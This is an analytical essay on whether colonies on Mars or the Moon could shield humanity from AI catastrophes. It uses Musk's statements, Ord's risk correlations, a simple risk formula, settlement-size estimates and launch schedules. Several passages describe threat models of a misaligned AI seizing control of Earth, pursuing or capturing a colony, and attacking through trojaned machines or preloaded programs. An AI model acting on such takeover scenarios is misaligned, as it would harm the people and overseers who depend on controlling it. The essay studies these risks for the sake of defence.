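# Which AI catastrophes could space colonies protect against?

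## The claim that distance protects, and the four threats

Space dispersal, the spread of people to lasting settlements beyond Earth, appeals to people for several reasons, including science, adventure, minerals, politics and insurance against extinction. Apart from a few astronauts, all humans live on Earth, so a disaster that ruined the planet could end the species. An independent colony, meaning a settlement that governs itself and could survive and grow indefinitely without ships or messages from Earth, would leave someone alive. It would serve as a refuge, a place whose people survive or stay free when people on Earth do not.

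Settling more worlds lowers the chance of losing all of them only if disasters can strike some worlds and spare others. Suppose each world has a 10% chance of ruin in a given century. If disasters on different worlds are independent, the chance that all are ruined in that century is 1% for two worlds and 0.1% for three. If disasters always strike every world together, the chance stays at 10% however many worlds there are. A comet that hits Earth does not also hit Mars, but an engineered plague might cross on a ship. A hostile AI might cross as a radio signal, or already be running the colony's air supply.

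Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, is the best-known advocate of the insurance argument. In 2012 he told *Nature* that humanity needs "planetary redundancy" against a natural or man-made Armageddon. Next Nature's *A Space Faring Backup for Earth's Biota* (2012) presents the remark alongside similar pleas from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the science journalist William Burrows. At the SXSW festival, Musk said he preferred Mars to the Moon because a base farther from Earth would be more likely to survive a third world war, as Digital Trends' *Elon Musk calls for colony on Mars to prevent new dark age* reported. He also told the podcaster Joe Rogan that people should see the project as "a race against time" to make Mars self-sufficient before a nuclear war, a meteor or a slow decline makes that impossible, according to Deccan Herald's *The techno futuristic philosophy behind Elon Musk's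 mania*.

War and meteors are the easier cases for this argument. AI is a harder one.

### The objection that AI can travel too

Accounts of how the objection arose differ on an important point. In 2012 Musk met Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Hassabis visited him at his rocket factory. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, describes their conversation there, partly in Hassabis's own words. Musk explained that rockets to Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, since machines could surpass people and perhaps decide to get rid of them. Musk was silent for almost a minute. He later invested $5 million in DeepMind as a way to monitor the company.

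Isaacson describes AI as one more thing that could go wrong on Earth and doesn't mention it going to Mars. Someone who took only that from the conversation could reasonably conclude that colonizing Mars had become more urgent.

*Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history of the AI race by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), tells a sharper version of the story. In the passage, as copied out by the forum user StereoTrespasser, Hassabis replies that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) did not follow humanity to Mars and destroy it there too. Musk, who had not thought of this, is speechless. Fox News, relaying a Business Insider report, gives a third version, in which the AI that accompanies the settlers destroys the colony.

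"Follow" and "accompany" describe different dangers. An AI that follows the colonists has to cross space after the trouble starts on Earth, and they might see it coming or refuse its messages. An AI that accompanies them arrived in the cargo years before, because a Mars settlement needs a great deal of automation to keep its people breathing, and distance does not protect them from an AI already in the settlement. It is unclear from the accounts which danger Hassabis had in mind. The objection is strong if either is a real possibility, so the argument does not depend much on his exact words, which nobody can reconstruct.

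The investor Peter Thiel, who has known Musk since the 1990s, added to this story in a June 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. In his version, as UnHerd (2025) reports it, Hassabis says "my AI will be able to follow you to Mars" and Musk goes quiet. Thiel says that in 2024 Musk stopped believing in Mars as a political project, a place to build an alternative society, because he had come to think that "the socialist U.S. government, the woke A.I." would follow the settlers there.

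This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Says Elon Musk Doesn’t Understand His Own Robot Revolution* quotes the passage at length. Thiel describes a dinner at which he said he would want to leave the country if Donald Trump lost the election, and Musk answered, "There's nowhere to go." About two hours later, at home, Thiel inferred from this remark about American politics that Musk had lost faith in Mars. The dates also fit badly. UnHerd says the Hassabis conversation changed Musk's mind, but the other accounts put that conversation in 2012, twelve years earlier, and Musk went on arguing for Mars in between, even while he was concerned with AI. In 2023, in a conversation about how to make AI safe, he told Isaacson that "Getting to Mars is now far more pressing." UnHerd itself notes that in May 2025 he was still calling colonisation of Mars essential to the survival of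 civilisation.

Thiel's story still adds something to the objection. In his version, a government and its AI follow the settlers, and the colony can fail at its purpose without anyone dying.

### Musk's statements in 2026

In February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX had turned to the Moon first. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026) reported that he thought a "self-growing city" there might take less than ten years, compared with more than twenty for Mars, the more distant refuge.

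That July he answered a critic who had suggested that he overlooked dangers that start on Earth and reach Mars. According to Basenor's *Musk on Mars*, a post on a vendor's blog, Musk wrote that he had "always known that dangers from Earth will also pose dangers to Mars." The Russian technology site iXBT summarizes his reply in *Огромное расстояние до Марса = карантин от пандемии, защита от цифрового вируса* (2026). The journey to Mars takes about six months, which acts as an automatic quarantine, so a deadly pandemic could not spread immediately from one planet to the other. Signals also take some 4 to 20 minutes to reach Mars, and Musk thinks this delay might give colonists time to stop a computer virus or an AI attack.

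Musk claims that Mars would considerably lower the risk that consciousness disappears, not that it would be safe, and he adds that exploration inspires him more than risk reduction does. But his reply combines two very different protections, since people and cargo take months to arrive while data takes minutes. Whether a delay of minutes helps against an AI attack depends on what a colony does with the messages it receives.

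On December 1, in the first episode of Tablet magazine's podcast *God Coded*, Musk made a different proposal, suggesting that people gather as much human knowledge as they can, perhaps all of it, and store copies on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. He gave no timeline, budget or technical plan, according to Entrevue. He cited Rome, whose aqueducts later generations forgot how to build, and drew on Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which scientists on a remote planet preserve knowledge to shorten a dark age. He listed a natural catastrophe, a thermonuclear war and an out-of-control superintelligence among the possible causes of a new dark age. He put the chance that such an AI destroys all or most of humanity at "not zero", according to Vedomosti's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026). He also thought that if humanity wastes the present period of technical progress, the next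 one might be several thousand years away.

An archive is much cheaper than a colony, but it doesn't keep anyone alive. If people survive a catastrophe, an archive could help them restore what was destroyed, provided that they can reach it or receive its contents and that nothing prevents them from using what they learn. These conditions could conceivably be met after a war or a plague. The last one fails if a superintelligence has taken over the planet, and a library on the Moon would not end its control. Musk listed rogue AI and thermonuclear war together, but they require quite different remedies.

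### Four ways to lose

"An AI catastrophe" covers several such cases, and the table separates four of them. The first is a misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not accept.

| Threat | What people lose | How fast | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sudden takeover**: a misaligned AI seizes decisive control | Control over their future, possibly every life | Hours to months | The AI, in possession of Earth |
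| **Gradual disempowerment**: people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them | Control, a step at a time, with no single seizure of power | Years to decades | No enemy with a plan, but an economy and states that run without people |
| **Misuse for mass harm**: people use AI to make or deliver weapons, such as engineered pathogens, that could kill on a vast scale | Lives, and perhaps the knowledge and industry that depended on them | Days to a few years | Usually nobody able to hunt for survivors |
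| **Totalitarian lock-in**: a regime uses AI to make its total control effectively permanent | Political freedom | A coup or a slow tightening, and then no end | The regime, with a planet's resources |

The last column matters most to a colony. A pathogen does not pursue the people it missed, so once the colony has kept it out for long enough, the danger from that outbreak is over and the colonists can start to think about going back. A misaligned AI or a regime is still there the next year, knows where the colony is, and can try again with more resources than before, so escaping once is not enough.

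The four threats overlap. A state might release a pathogen and survive its own attack, in which case mass harm would still leave an adversary. A takeover might spare most people but leave them with no say. Gradual disempowerment might end in a dictatorship, or make people so dependent on AI that a later takeover needs no fight. Gradual disempowerment also differs from the other threats in how it bears on the insurance argument, because there may never be a day when it is clear that the catastrophe has happened on Earth and that the colony should cut the link.

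The best-known ranking of how likely such dangers are to affect several planets at once comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. It appears in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risks (risks of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects). Ord considers disease, war, tyranny and the permanent locking-in of bad values partly correlated between planets, meaning that if one of them strikes a planet, it is somewhat more likely to strike the others. He puts unaligned artificial general intelligence in a small group of risks that are "almost completely correlated", where a disaster on one planet will likely affect them all. His other example is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. Ord concludes that settling other planets would not be enough to eliminate existential risk.

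Most of the threats in the table fit Ord's scheme. Engineered pathogens correspond to disease and lock-in to tyranny, both of which are in the partly correlated group. Ord thinks distance will hardly help against sudden takeover, but others dispute this because a misaligned AI needs a way into a colony and a reason to target it. Gradual disempowerment has no obvious place in his scheme. It could reach a colony through trade, or the colonists could bring it on themselves by automating for the same reasons people on Earth did.

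### Putting the correlation into a formula

Ord's ranking covers which threats could spread to a colony. The protection a colony offers depends just as much on whether it exists before the catastrophe. A short formula combines the two considerations.

Let p be the chance that a given catastrophe strikes Earth in some period, say a century. Let s, the survival chance, be the chance that when it strikes, a colony exists that can live without Earth. And let c, the reach, be the chance that the same catastrophe also destroys or captures such a colony, whether it arrives later or was in the cargo from the start. The colony has to exist and also escape, which happens with chance s(1 − c). In every other case nobody is left outside the catastrophe. So the chance that everyone is lost is

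p[1 − s(1 − c)].

Suppose p = 10% and s = 0.5. If the reach is almost total, with c = 0.95, then s(1 − c) is 0.025, so the colony removes a fortieth of the danger and the chance that everyone is lost is 9.75%. If the reach is short, with c = 0.2, then s(1 − c) is 0.4, so the same colony removes two fifths of the danger and the chance falls to 6%. If s = 0, there is no colony to save anyone, and the chance stays at 10% however well distance protects.

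These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Ord attached no figures to his correlations, so 0.95 and 0.2 stand in for "almost completely" and "somewhat". The structure of the formula doesn't depend on them. Because the two factors multiply, a colony reduces the risk only slightly if either factor is small. A colony with a 5% chance of being ready in time, facing a threat with a reach of only 0.2, lowers the risk from 10% to 9.6%, about as small a reduction as when the AI nearly always reaches the colony.

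The value of c also depends on the period considered, at least where an adversary remains. Suppose that a regime or an AI on Earth has a 2% chance each year of capturing the colony. After ten years c is about 0.18, and the colony looks like a good refuge, but after a hundred years c is about 0.87. The risk from a one-off plague does not keep accumulating in this way, which is another reason not to use the same value of c for different threats.

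The meaning of "lost" also has to change with the threat. For a plague, it means dead. For totalitarian lock-in, it means that nobody anywhere is free, and for gradual disempowerment, that nobody anywhere still controls their own affairs. In both of these cases, billions of people may be alive and some of them comfortable. A colony whose people survive as subjects of Earth's regime counts as captured.

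A colony that escapes may still be unable to help Earth. The recovery chance, r, is the chance that it can later restore what Earth lost. In the favourable case above, 4 of the 10 percentage points end with a colony that got away. If r were 0.25, one of those four would end with Earth restored. In the other three, a small society would live on alone beside a dead or captive planet, which is far better than nothing but less than the word "backup" suggests.

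The formula also assumes that the colony adds no risk of its own, so p is the same whether or not anyone builds it. Some critics of space settlement reject this assumption. Where the reach is 0.95, the benefit is a quarter of a percentage point, and a small increase in risk would be enough to cancel it.

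## What a colony needs to live without Earth, and when one could exist

Musk told the television host Jesse Watters that a settlement on Mars must be able to grow by itself once the supply ships stop, whether civilisation on Earth ended "with a bang or a whimper" (Fox News, *Mars is life insurance for life collectively, says Elon Musk*). If the colonists still need the ships, he said, "we have not created life insurance".

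Only colonies that pass this test therefore count toward the survival chance, s. A base of 5,000 people with a good hospital adds nothing to s if its last water pump fails nine years after the final delivery. So s depends on how much the colonists can make for themselves and whether they learn to make it in time.

### What the colonists have to make

A resident of the International Space Station uses 5.88 kg of air, 28 litres of water and 10.5 kg of food a week, according to NASA figures used in *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (Arguello, Hammer and colleagues, 2023). Equipment on the station already recycles air and water, but nobody has yet found a way to keep producing food in low gravity, so the paper's simulated colony gets its food from Earth. At 10.5 kg each per week, 10,000 colonists would eat about 5,500 tonnes a year, and they would have to grow all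 of it once the ships stopped.

Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, describes how a small group might survive on Mars. The settlers would dig water out of icy ground and split some of it to get oxygen. They would live under a dome at about a third of Earth's sea-level air pressure, with 80% oxygen, and grow crops in glass greenhouses with reflectors behind them to gather enough light. They would mix soil from crushed rock, salts, water and organic waste. Solar cells would supply electricity, methane from plant matter would run the engines, and mirrors would heat the furnaces. A few metres of Martian dirt on the roof would stop most of the radiation, though Salotti thinks settlers might accept thinner shielding to have windows and sunlight, which would reduce their average life expectancy by three to five years.

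All of this wears out. Salotti estimates that vehicles, computers and robots last around ten years and solar cells about fifteen, and he expects walls and roofs to crack after two or three decades. If everything is in working order when a colony loses contact with Earth, it therefore has roughly a decade, plus whatever time its spare parts add, before it has to live on what it can manufacture.

Then the chain of industries gets long. A new solar cell needs purified silicon, which needs a furnace with heat-resistant bricks and temperature control. An antibiotic needs clean fermentation tanks, solvents and a laboratory to check the result. Computer chips are probably the worst case. Makers of advanced chips buy machines and ultrapure chemicals from specialist firms in several countries, and no country has the whole chain. Colonists could settle for older, cruder chips, but they would still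 need a factory to make them and other factories to make its parts. Salotti avoids the problem by assuming that people can do everything survival requires without computers or robots, though he concedes that making solar cells and spacesuits that way would be difficult.

A colony also needs healthy reproduction, which industry may not be able to supply. No woman has given birth off Earth, and nobody knows whether a child would grow up healthy in Martian gravity, a little over a third of Earth's. According to *Mars Colonization*, a 2018 review of the obstacles to settlement, a colony's future depends on early settlers having enough viable children, with newcomers from Earth becoming a secondary source of residents over time. After a catastrophe no newcomers would arrive, so if pregnancy goes badly on Mars, s is zero even if the colony can grow all its own food.

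People in a shelter on Earth face a shorter list, since they can eventually open the door and breathe.

### Twenty-two people, a hundred and ten, or a million

Published estimates of the smallest workable colony run from 22 people to a million. They differ so much mainly because they answer different questions.

The figure of 22 is the smallest starting population that proved stable in an agent-based model by Arguello and colleagues, which simulates each settler separately, week by week. Every settler has two skills and one of four personality types, which determines how well they handle stress. Settlers pair up to do jobs that need both their skills. Accidents halve the stores of food, water or air, and supply ships sometimes fail to arrive. The researchers ran the model five times for each starting population, over 28 simulated years, and counted a population as stable if it stayed at ten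 or more settlers or climbed back to ten within a year and a half.

It's hard to read much into the threshold of 22. Groups of 26 and 38 failed while groups of 30 and 34 passed, which looks more like luck over five runs than a true minimum. The simulated colony also depends on Earth throughout. A ship arrives every 78 weeks with 78 weeks' worth of food, and it may also bring four new settlers. Over 28 years that allows 18 visits and up to 72 newcomers, more than three times the founding group. Real ships could not come that often, because Earth and Mars line up for the trip only every 26 months. The researchers also list local production among their assumptions but later write that they assumed none. The set-up is reasonable for their purpose, which was to study how personality and stress affect a mining outpost, but it doesn't show how many people a colony would need after losing Earth.

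Salotti does ask about that colony. He compares the hours of work that survival demands with the hours that people have. By the figures he published, a lone settler would need about 58,700 hours of work per Martian year to do everything, from mining to dentistry, and a Martian year has only 16,487 hours. Company helps because people share things. One oxygen plant can serve everybody, while picking fruit takes about as long per kilogram in a big group as in a small one. Salotti captures this by dividing the hours r that each task would cost a lone settler by a "sharing factor", the number of settlers n raised to some power a between 0 and 1. The group survives if, added up over all tasks,

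Σ r / nᵃ < 0.3125 × T,

where T is the length of the planet's year in hours and 0.3125 is the share of it that an average settler can work. For managing the air a is 0.7, so with 110 people each person's burden falls by a factor of 27. For agriculture a is 0.3, and the burden falls only by a factor of four. Salotti reports that the inequality first holds at 110 people.

Salotti's figure of 110 is less certain than it looks, and he himself calls it a rough estimate. The inputs are educated guesses with wide ranges, such as 5,640 hours for producing metal, give or take 3,800. The limit of 0.3125 also seems to contain an error. Salotti allows ten hours a day for sleep, meals and washing, then takes off a quarter for children, the old and the infirm. That should leave three quarters of fourteen hours, or 43.75% of a day, but he appears to have taken three quarters of the ten. With his published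 hours and powers, the inequality gives a minimum of about 250 people using his limit and about 93 using the corrected one. The method therefore supports a minimum of roughly one hundred to a few hundred people, and 110 is a fair representative of that range.

He also assumes a finished, working base and leaves bad luck, such as a fire, a feud or a run of infertility, to later simulations. Genetic estimates of the minimum population vary. Salotti cites a study of interstellar crews that found more than 98 people sufficient, while *Mars Colonization* cites the astronomer Chris Impey's minimum of 5,000.

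In a 2017 paper, Musk wrote that a self-sustaining city on Mars would need at least a million people and would take 40 to 100 years, according to Fortune (2017). He does not derive the figure of a million. At 100 passengers per ship, moving that many people would take 10,000 voyages. Ships can leave only every 26 months, so finishing in 40 years would take about 540 ships at each opportunity, and finishing in 100 years about 220. Births on Mars would lower these numbers, and cargo would raise them a good deal.

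### A village or an industrial society

Salotti's 110 people and Musk's million are different targets. About a quarter of the 110 are too young, old or ill to work. The others spend half their working time on raising children, health care, cooking and the rest of social life. That leaves the equivalent of about forty full-time workers for the farms, mines, furnaces, power plant, chemical works and building sites. The colonists might stay alive, but they would not make chips or rockets, and Salotti expects them to reach a modern society only "after centuries of development".

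A city of a million people is meant to sustain a modern society. Some people could work full-time at grinding lenses or making insulin, and there would be others to replace them when they die. Nobody has shown whether a million people would be enough.

The right target depends on the threat. After a plague, the village has all the time it needs, because no enemy is looking for it. But a village that cannot replace its own radios would struggle to resist a hostile AI or a regime that controls Earth, let alone free anyone from them. Setting the bar for s at 110 people would give a higher s, but the recovery chance, r, would then be close to zero for those threats.

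In *A City on Mars* (2023), a critique of settlement plans, the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith write that the present age is "simply not golden enough to deliver an independent Mars economy" (quoted in Skran 2024). Dale Skran of the National Space Society replies in *Critique of “A City on Mars” and Other Writings Opposing Space Settlement* (2024) that this is far from obvious. SpaceX has brought costs down after decades of stagnation, and he believes another 50 years of such progress could make reaching space as easy as flying to Australia. He reads the Weinersmiths as advising people to wait for better technology, and objects that difficult technology seldom arrives unless somebody works hard on it.

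Skran, though, concedes nearly all of the case against space settlements as a refuge from AI. He calls a near-term backup a "straw man" that hardly anyone but Musk proposes, and suspects that Musk doesn't believe his own dates. He wants to spend ten years building a self-supporting economy in low Earth orbit and then 50 years building one between Earth and the Moon. The first free-floating settlements would come only after that and would still depend on Earth. A truly self-sustaining civilisation would follow hundreds of years later. He allows that construction of an independent settlement may not start for 100 years.

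Skran argues for hurrying because nobody knows how long humanity will remain able to settle space. If the time is very short, people will die out whatever they do, and if it is very long, they can take their time. Effort changes the outcome only if the time is somewhere in between, so he would push now. This is a decent argument for starting, but it shouldn't reassure anyone who expects the danger within a few decades, because by Skran's own schedule even pushing now would be too late.

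### The schedule in late 2026

Starship, the rocket meant to carry all this, had its best flight yet in November 2026. It was the 15th flight and only the second to reach orbit. Dunn (2026) reported in *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms* that the ship circled Earth 14 times and the launch tower's arms caught it 22 hours after launch. The booster exploded on its way back. SpaceX has never recovered both stages from a single mission, and the heat shield is not yet fully reusable, according to Ya Libnan's *SpaceX Starship returns to landing pad from orbit* (2026).

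The larger gap is refuelling. Starship has to take on fuel from tanker ships in space to go beyond Earth orbit, and SpaceX had not yet demonstrated this before the 15th flight, according to Cyprus Mail's *SpaceX to attempt first Starship spacecraft recovery on land in 15th flight* (2026). Musk said he expected weekly launches by the first half of 2027, but Tesla Mag's *Starship vol 16* (2026) reported that on December 1 neither SpaceX nor the American aviation regulator had announced a date for the next launch.

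A launch window to Mars opened in November 2026. Space Daily's *Five uncrewed Starship rockets are projected to launch toward Mars* (2026) reported in June that five uncrewed ships were still projected to leave in that window. In July, Musk was aiming to send the first materials to the Moon and Mars before the end of the year, according to Zimmerman's *Elon Musk’s plans to colonize space launches this year* (2026). Starship will almost certainly miss the window, because it does not yet have refuelling and its next flight is not scheduled. The following windows are around the start of 2029 and in the spring of 2031.

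SpaceX had already put the Moon first in February. The Independent's *Elon Musk’s new plan for a lunar city revealed* gave March 2027 as the target for an uncrewed landing. NASA and SpaceX expect to put astronauts on the surface by 2028, but Cyprus Mail reports that analysts and engineers expect a delay. Musk's ambitions grew over the summer anyway. Folk (2026), in *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*, reported that he hoped to take tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten years, a figure he admitted was rather outrageous given that only about a dozen people have ever been there. He also promised the first people on Mars within five years and thousands in ten to twelve, according to TMTPost's *马斯克绘太空蓝图* (2026).

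Musk's record suggests that his dates for reaching Mars are too optimistic. In 2011 he gave ten years as the best case for putting astronauts on Mars and fifteen to twenty as the worst, and in 2016 he said that passengers might leave in 2024, according to AFP's *SpaceX shifts focus from Mars to Moon, Musk says* (2026). His newest promise points to 2031, so the date has moved back seven years in the ten years since 2016.

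Growing food without Earth's help is also harder on the Moon. Its nights last about 14 days, so crops might need full artificial lighting and the power to run it, and Salotti warns that 110 people could be too few there. Turning to the Moon may bring the first city sooner but do little to help a colony survive without Earth.

| Who gives the estimate | What would exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, July 2026 (TMTPost) | A self-sufficient city on the Moon | By about 2036 |
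| Musk, February 2026 (AFP) | A "self-growing" city on Mars | After 2046 |
| Musk, 2017 (Fortune) | A self-sustaining civilisation on Mars | 2071 to 2131, if its 40 to 100 years start in 2031 |
| Skran | An independent settlement in space | Building may not start until about 2124 |

### Whether AI arrives first

Forecasters disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive. This section uses 2030 as an early date for superintelligence and 2050 as a late one. Even by Musk's own forecasts, none of the colonies in the table will exist by 2030. Two will exist by 2050 if he keeps to his schedule, which he has never done with his Mars plans. A reader who gives him a 10% chance of doing so would set s at about 0.1 for a catastrophe in 2050 and at practically zero for one in 2030.

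Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, thinks this order of events is typical of the universe. Astronomers have searched for signs of other civilisations for some 60 years without finding any. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), Garrett proposes that this is because AI is a "great filter", a barrier that stops nearly all civilisations before others can notice them. He suggests that civilisations build superintelligence before they have a lasting home on a second planet. The AI, or a war fought with AI, then destroys them, so they send out radio signals for only 100 to 200 years.

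Our failure to detect other civilisations is weak evidence for this. Garrett multiplies estimates of how often planets, life, intelligence and technology arise, and with optimistic values he gets one or two civilisations in the galaxy at any time. He also notes that biologists put some of those values many orders of magnitude lower. If they are right, we would detect no other civilisations even if AI never harmed anyone.

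But his comparison of the two technologies holds whether or not aliens exist. Progress in AI depends mostly on computation and data, and an AI may be able to improve itself with almost no physical constraints. Settlement is constrained by energy, materials and a lethal environment. Garrett writes that superintelligence could come within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement may take many decades, "possibly centuries". Skran, who has good reason to be hopeful, gives a similar estimate for settlement.

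The danger from AI does not all fall on the day somebody switches on the first superintelligence, so s may be above zero for AI in general. Suppose that 80% of this century's risk comes before 2060, when s is 0.02, and the other 20% comes later, when s is 0.5. The average is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.12, of which 0.10 comes from the later years. A colony begun today would therefore be useful mostly if people had already survived the first decades of advanced AI without it.

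AI might also help to build the colony, and Garrett himself calls it "likely to be a key tool" for the breakthroughs that settlement needs. It could design closed ecosystems, breed crops, and operate machines where people would rather not work. It would do less to speed up the schedule, because it can't change when Earth and Mars are close enough for the trip. If SpaceX sends cargo in the 2029 and 2031 launch windows and people in 2033, the settlers would arrive late that year, after a six-month journey.

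The other limit is timing. An AI able to plan and run an industrial base on Mars would be nearly as capable as the AI that people fear, or might already be that AI. It would help the colony only if it arrived well before the disaster. In a sudden takeover, it might arrive only months before. If people lose control gradually, or a regime extends its power over decades, there could be time to build a whole city, although the companies, states and machines involved in the catastrophe would also be building it.

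### Regrowth, and what robots would change

Assume the best about all of this. When the ships stop, 10,000 people live on Mars, they can make everything they need, and their number grows by 2% a year. After t years there are 10,000 × 1.02ᵗ of them. They reach a million when 1.02ᵗ = 100, so

t = ln 100 / ln 1.02 ≈ 233 years.

At 2% growth, the population doubles about every 35 years and needs between six and seven doublings, which would take roughly 210 to 245 years. At 1% growth, it would take about 460 years. Salotti's 110 settlers would also need about 460 years, growing at 2%.

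Growth of two per cent a year would be hard to sustain. The world's population has grown about that fast only around the 1960s, when its growth rate peaked. Each woman in the colony would need to have, on average, about three and a half children who survive to become parents, generation after generation, and the colony would need new housing, greenhouses and air for all of them.

Industry that depends on human labor grows about as fast as the population. Self-replicating industry, meaning machines that build more machines of their own kind from local materials, could grow much faster. A stock of machines that doubles every year grows a hundredfold in 6.6 years, while the 10,000 colonists become about 11,400. Even if the machines took five years to double, hundredfold growth would take 33 years, compared with 233 at the rate of population growth. A colony could then have the industry of a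 million workers without having a million workers, though it would still need people for genetic diversity and to serve as judges and teachers.

Jim Cantrell, a member of SpaceX's founding team, says in Zimmerman's report that under the company's plans, "the robots build the settlement before the humans show up."

Self-replicating robots can replace supplies from Earth in the long run only if they can make every part from local materials. Suppose that when ships stop arriving, a colony has 1,000 robots that double in number every year and can build all of their own parts except one processor. The colony has 20,000 of these processors in store. They run out after about four and a half years, with 21,000 robots at work. If each robot lasts ten years, as Salotti assumes for modern tools, the last one stops less than fifteen years after the ships do. By then the colonists may not know how to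 do the work by hand, if they ever did. Almost complete self-replication would help the colony for about a decade and then leave it worse off than Salotti's villagers with their iron tools.

A colony can also depend on Earth for software. Cantrell expects that robots will not each carry a capable AI and will instead draw on "centralized compute" in a constellation of satellites, which SpaceX says could serve devices on the Moon as well as on Earth. That may be good engineering, but a lunar city whose robots rely on computers in Earth orbit would fail Musk's test on the first day of a takeover, even if it still had plenty of supplies. Mars is too far away for robots to be controlled this way in real time, so a colony there would need its own computers, but it could still rely on Earth for software repairs and new models.

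A colony could in principle end both dependences by having its own chip factory and its own AI. But a very capable AI would then run its air supply, few people would be able to take over from it, and the colonists might lose control of their machines even if nothing went wrong on Earth. In the formula, robots can raise both s and the reach, c. Suppose they raise s tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5, but also raise c from 0.2 to 0.9, because whatever goes wrong with AI on Earth is likely to go wrong with the colony's AI too. Then s(1 − c), the share of the danger that the colony removes, rises only from 0.04 to 0.05.

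## What distance blocks and what it lets through

A catastrophe on Earth could destroy or capture a colony through a sick passenger, a machine with a hidden fault, a radio message or a missile. It could also harm a colony by cutting off shipments the colony still needs. Distance delays some of these effects by years and others by minutes, so the reach, c, depends on which routes a given catastrophe can use.

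It depends most on the worst of them. If the routes are independent, and route i has a chance cᵢ of bringing the colony down, then

c = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…(1 − cₙ).

Suppose four routes have a 2% chance each and a fifth, messages, has a 60% chance. Then c is 0.63. Closing the four small routes completely would lower c only to 0.60, while halving the chance for messages would lower it to 0.35. A colony with excellent airlocks and an open data link is in roughly this position.

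### What comes by ship

The routes to Mars that need the least fuel open about every 26 months, when the planets line up, according to *Why Moon and Mars?*, a NASA comparison of the two destinations (Glaze, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). The journey usually takes 180 to 360 days, and occasionally as few as 120, according to *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, by the NASA engineers McBrayer, Chai and Judd. Musk's figure of six months is therefore near the short end. If an AI catastrophe struck Earth just after a launch window closed, the next ship on a low-fuel route would arrive more than two and a half years later.

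But that gap depends on fuel. McBrayer and colleagues also describe high-energy missions, whose crews start home after 30 to 50 days near Mars instead of waiting 300 to 600 days for a route that needs less fuel. An adversary with plenty of fuel could likewise leave Earth at other times.

As Musk says, the long trip works as a quarantine for people and the germs they carry. A radio warning would also overtake the ship, so colonists would hear of an outbreak months before the passengers arrived. They would then have to keep those passengers out, including some of their own relatives, perhaps for longer than the ship's food lasts.

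The voyage is much less likely to expose a faulty machine than an infected passenger. The passenger will probably fall ill on the way, but a processor with a hidden fault works perfectly until somebody triggers it. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy*, an essay on how people might govern distant settlements, predicts that construction robots, navigation systems, sensors and planning software will reach a new world before people settle there in large numbers. The machines that make the colonists' air may therefore have been running for years before the colonists can inspect them. The colonists would have to keep manual controls for air, water and power, and use parts simple enough to check or to make themselves.

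A missile would take months to reach Mars. A colony with good telescopes might see it coming but might not be able to stop it, and a pressurised town is easy to puncture. A laser beam would arrive in minutes, but it would spread out on the way. Even with perfect optics, the beam from a hypothetical billion-watt laser with a ten-metre mirror would be about 55 km wide at Mars's average distance and less than a thousandth as strong as the sunlight there. At the Moon, the same beam would be about 100 metres wide and a hundred times as strong as sunlight. Distance therefore gives Mars real protection from this kind of attack but gives the Moon very little. Whether an AI that had defeated humanity on Earth would pursue a colony at all depends more on its goals than on distance.

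### Whether a delay of minutes helps

Signals take about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars. Glaze and colleagues give a range of 4 to 24 minutes, but they also report that the closest approach on record was 56 million km, which light covers in a little over 3 minutes. McBrayer and colleagues calculate a maximum of about 22 minutes.

This delay would not give colonists the head start against an AI attack that Musk hopes for, because a warning travels at the same speed as the attack. If someone on Earth notices a hostile transmission an hour after it left, the warning reaches Mars an hour after the transmission does. The same would be true on the Moon or on Neptune. Distance gives colonists extra time only when the threat travels more slowly than the news of it, as a ship does.

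The delay does help if the attacker has to see how the system responds before trying again, because each attempt then takes a full round trip. At Mars's average distance of 225 million km, a round trip takes 25 minutes. A hundred exchanges that might take seconds on Earth would take almost 42 hours, and somebody might notice the intrusion in that time.

But an attacker can avoid the signal delay by sending a program that makes its attempts on the spot. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs NASA's Mars rovers, cannot steer them live, so it sends each one a route to follow. *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how JPL first let an AI on Earth choose the route, in December 2025. One of Anthropic's Claude models studied images taken from orbit and chose the waypoints. Engineers tested the resulting commands on a virtual replica of the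 rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, and then sent them to Mars. The rover drove 210 metres on one day and 246 on another. The delay did not interfere with the drives because the rover already had its instructions. Engineers did the safety check on Earth before transmission, but a colony that distrusted Earth would have to do it on arrival, with its own replica and experts.

People can change software remotely even when a signal takes most of a day to arrive. The probe Voyager 1 stopped sending readable data in November 2023 because a memory chip had failed. Engineers split up the code that the chip had held, adjusted it and moved the first part elsewhere in the computer's memory. Signals took 22.5 hours each way, so the engineers sent the change on April 18, 2024, and learned on April 20 that it had worked, according to JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates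 to Earth* (2024).

The engineers had taken months to find the fault. IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone* reported that when the probe's data failed again in November 2026, NASA warned that it might need weeks or longer to identify the cause. So a long delay seriously hinders anyone who has to work out what is happening at the other end, but only slightly hinders someone who already knows what to send. An attacker who had studied the colony's machines in advance, perhaps because the same company built them for use on Earth, would have little left to work out.

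### Sending a terabyte to Mars

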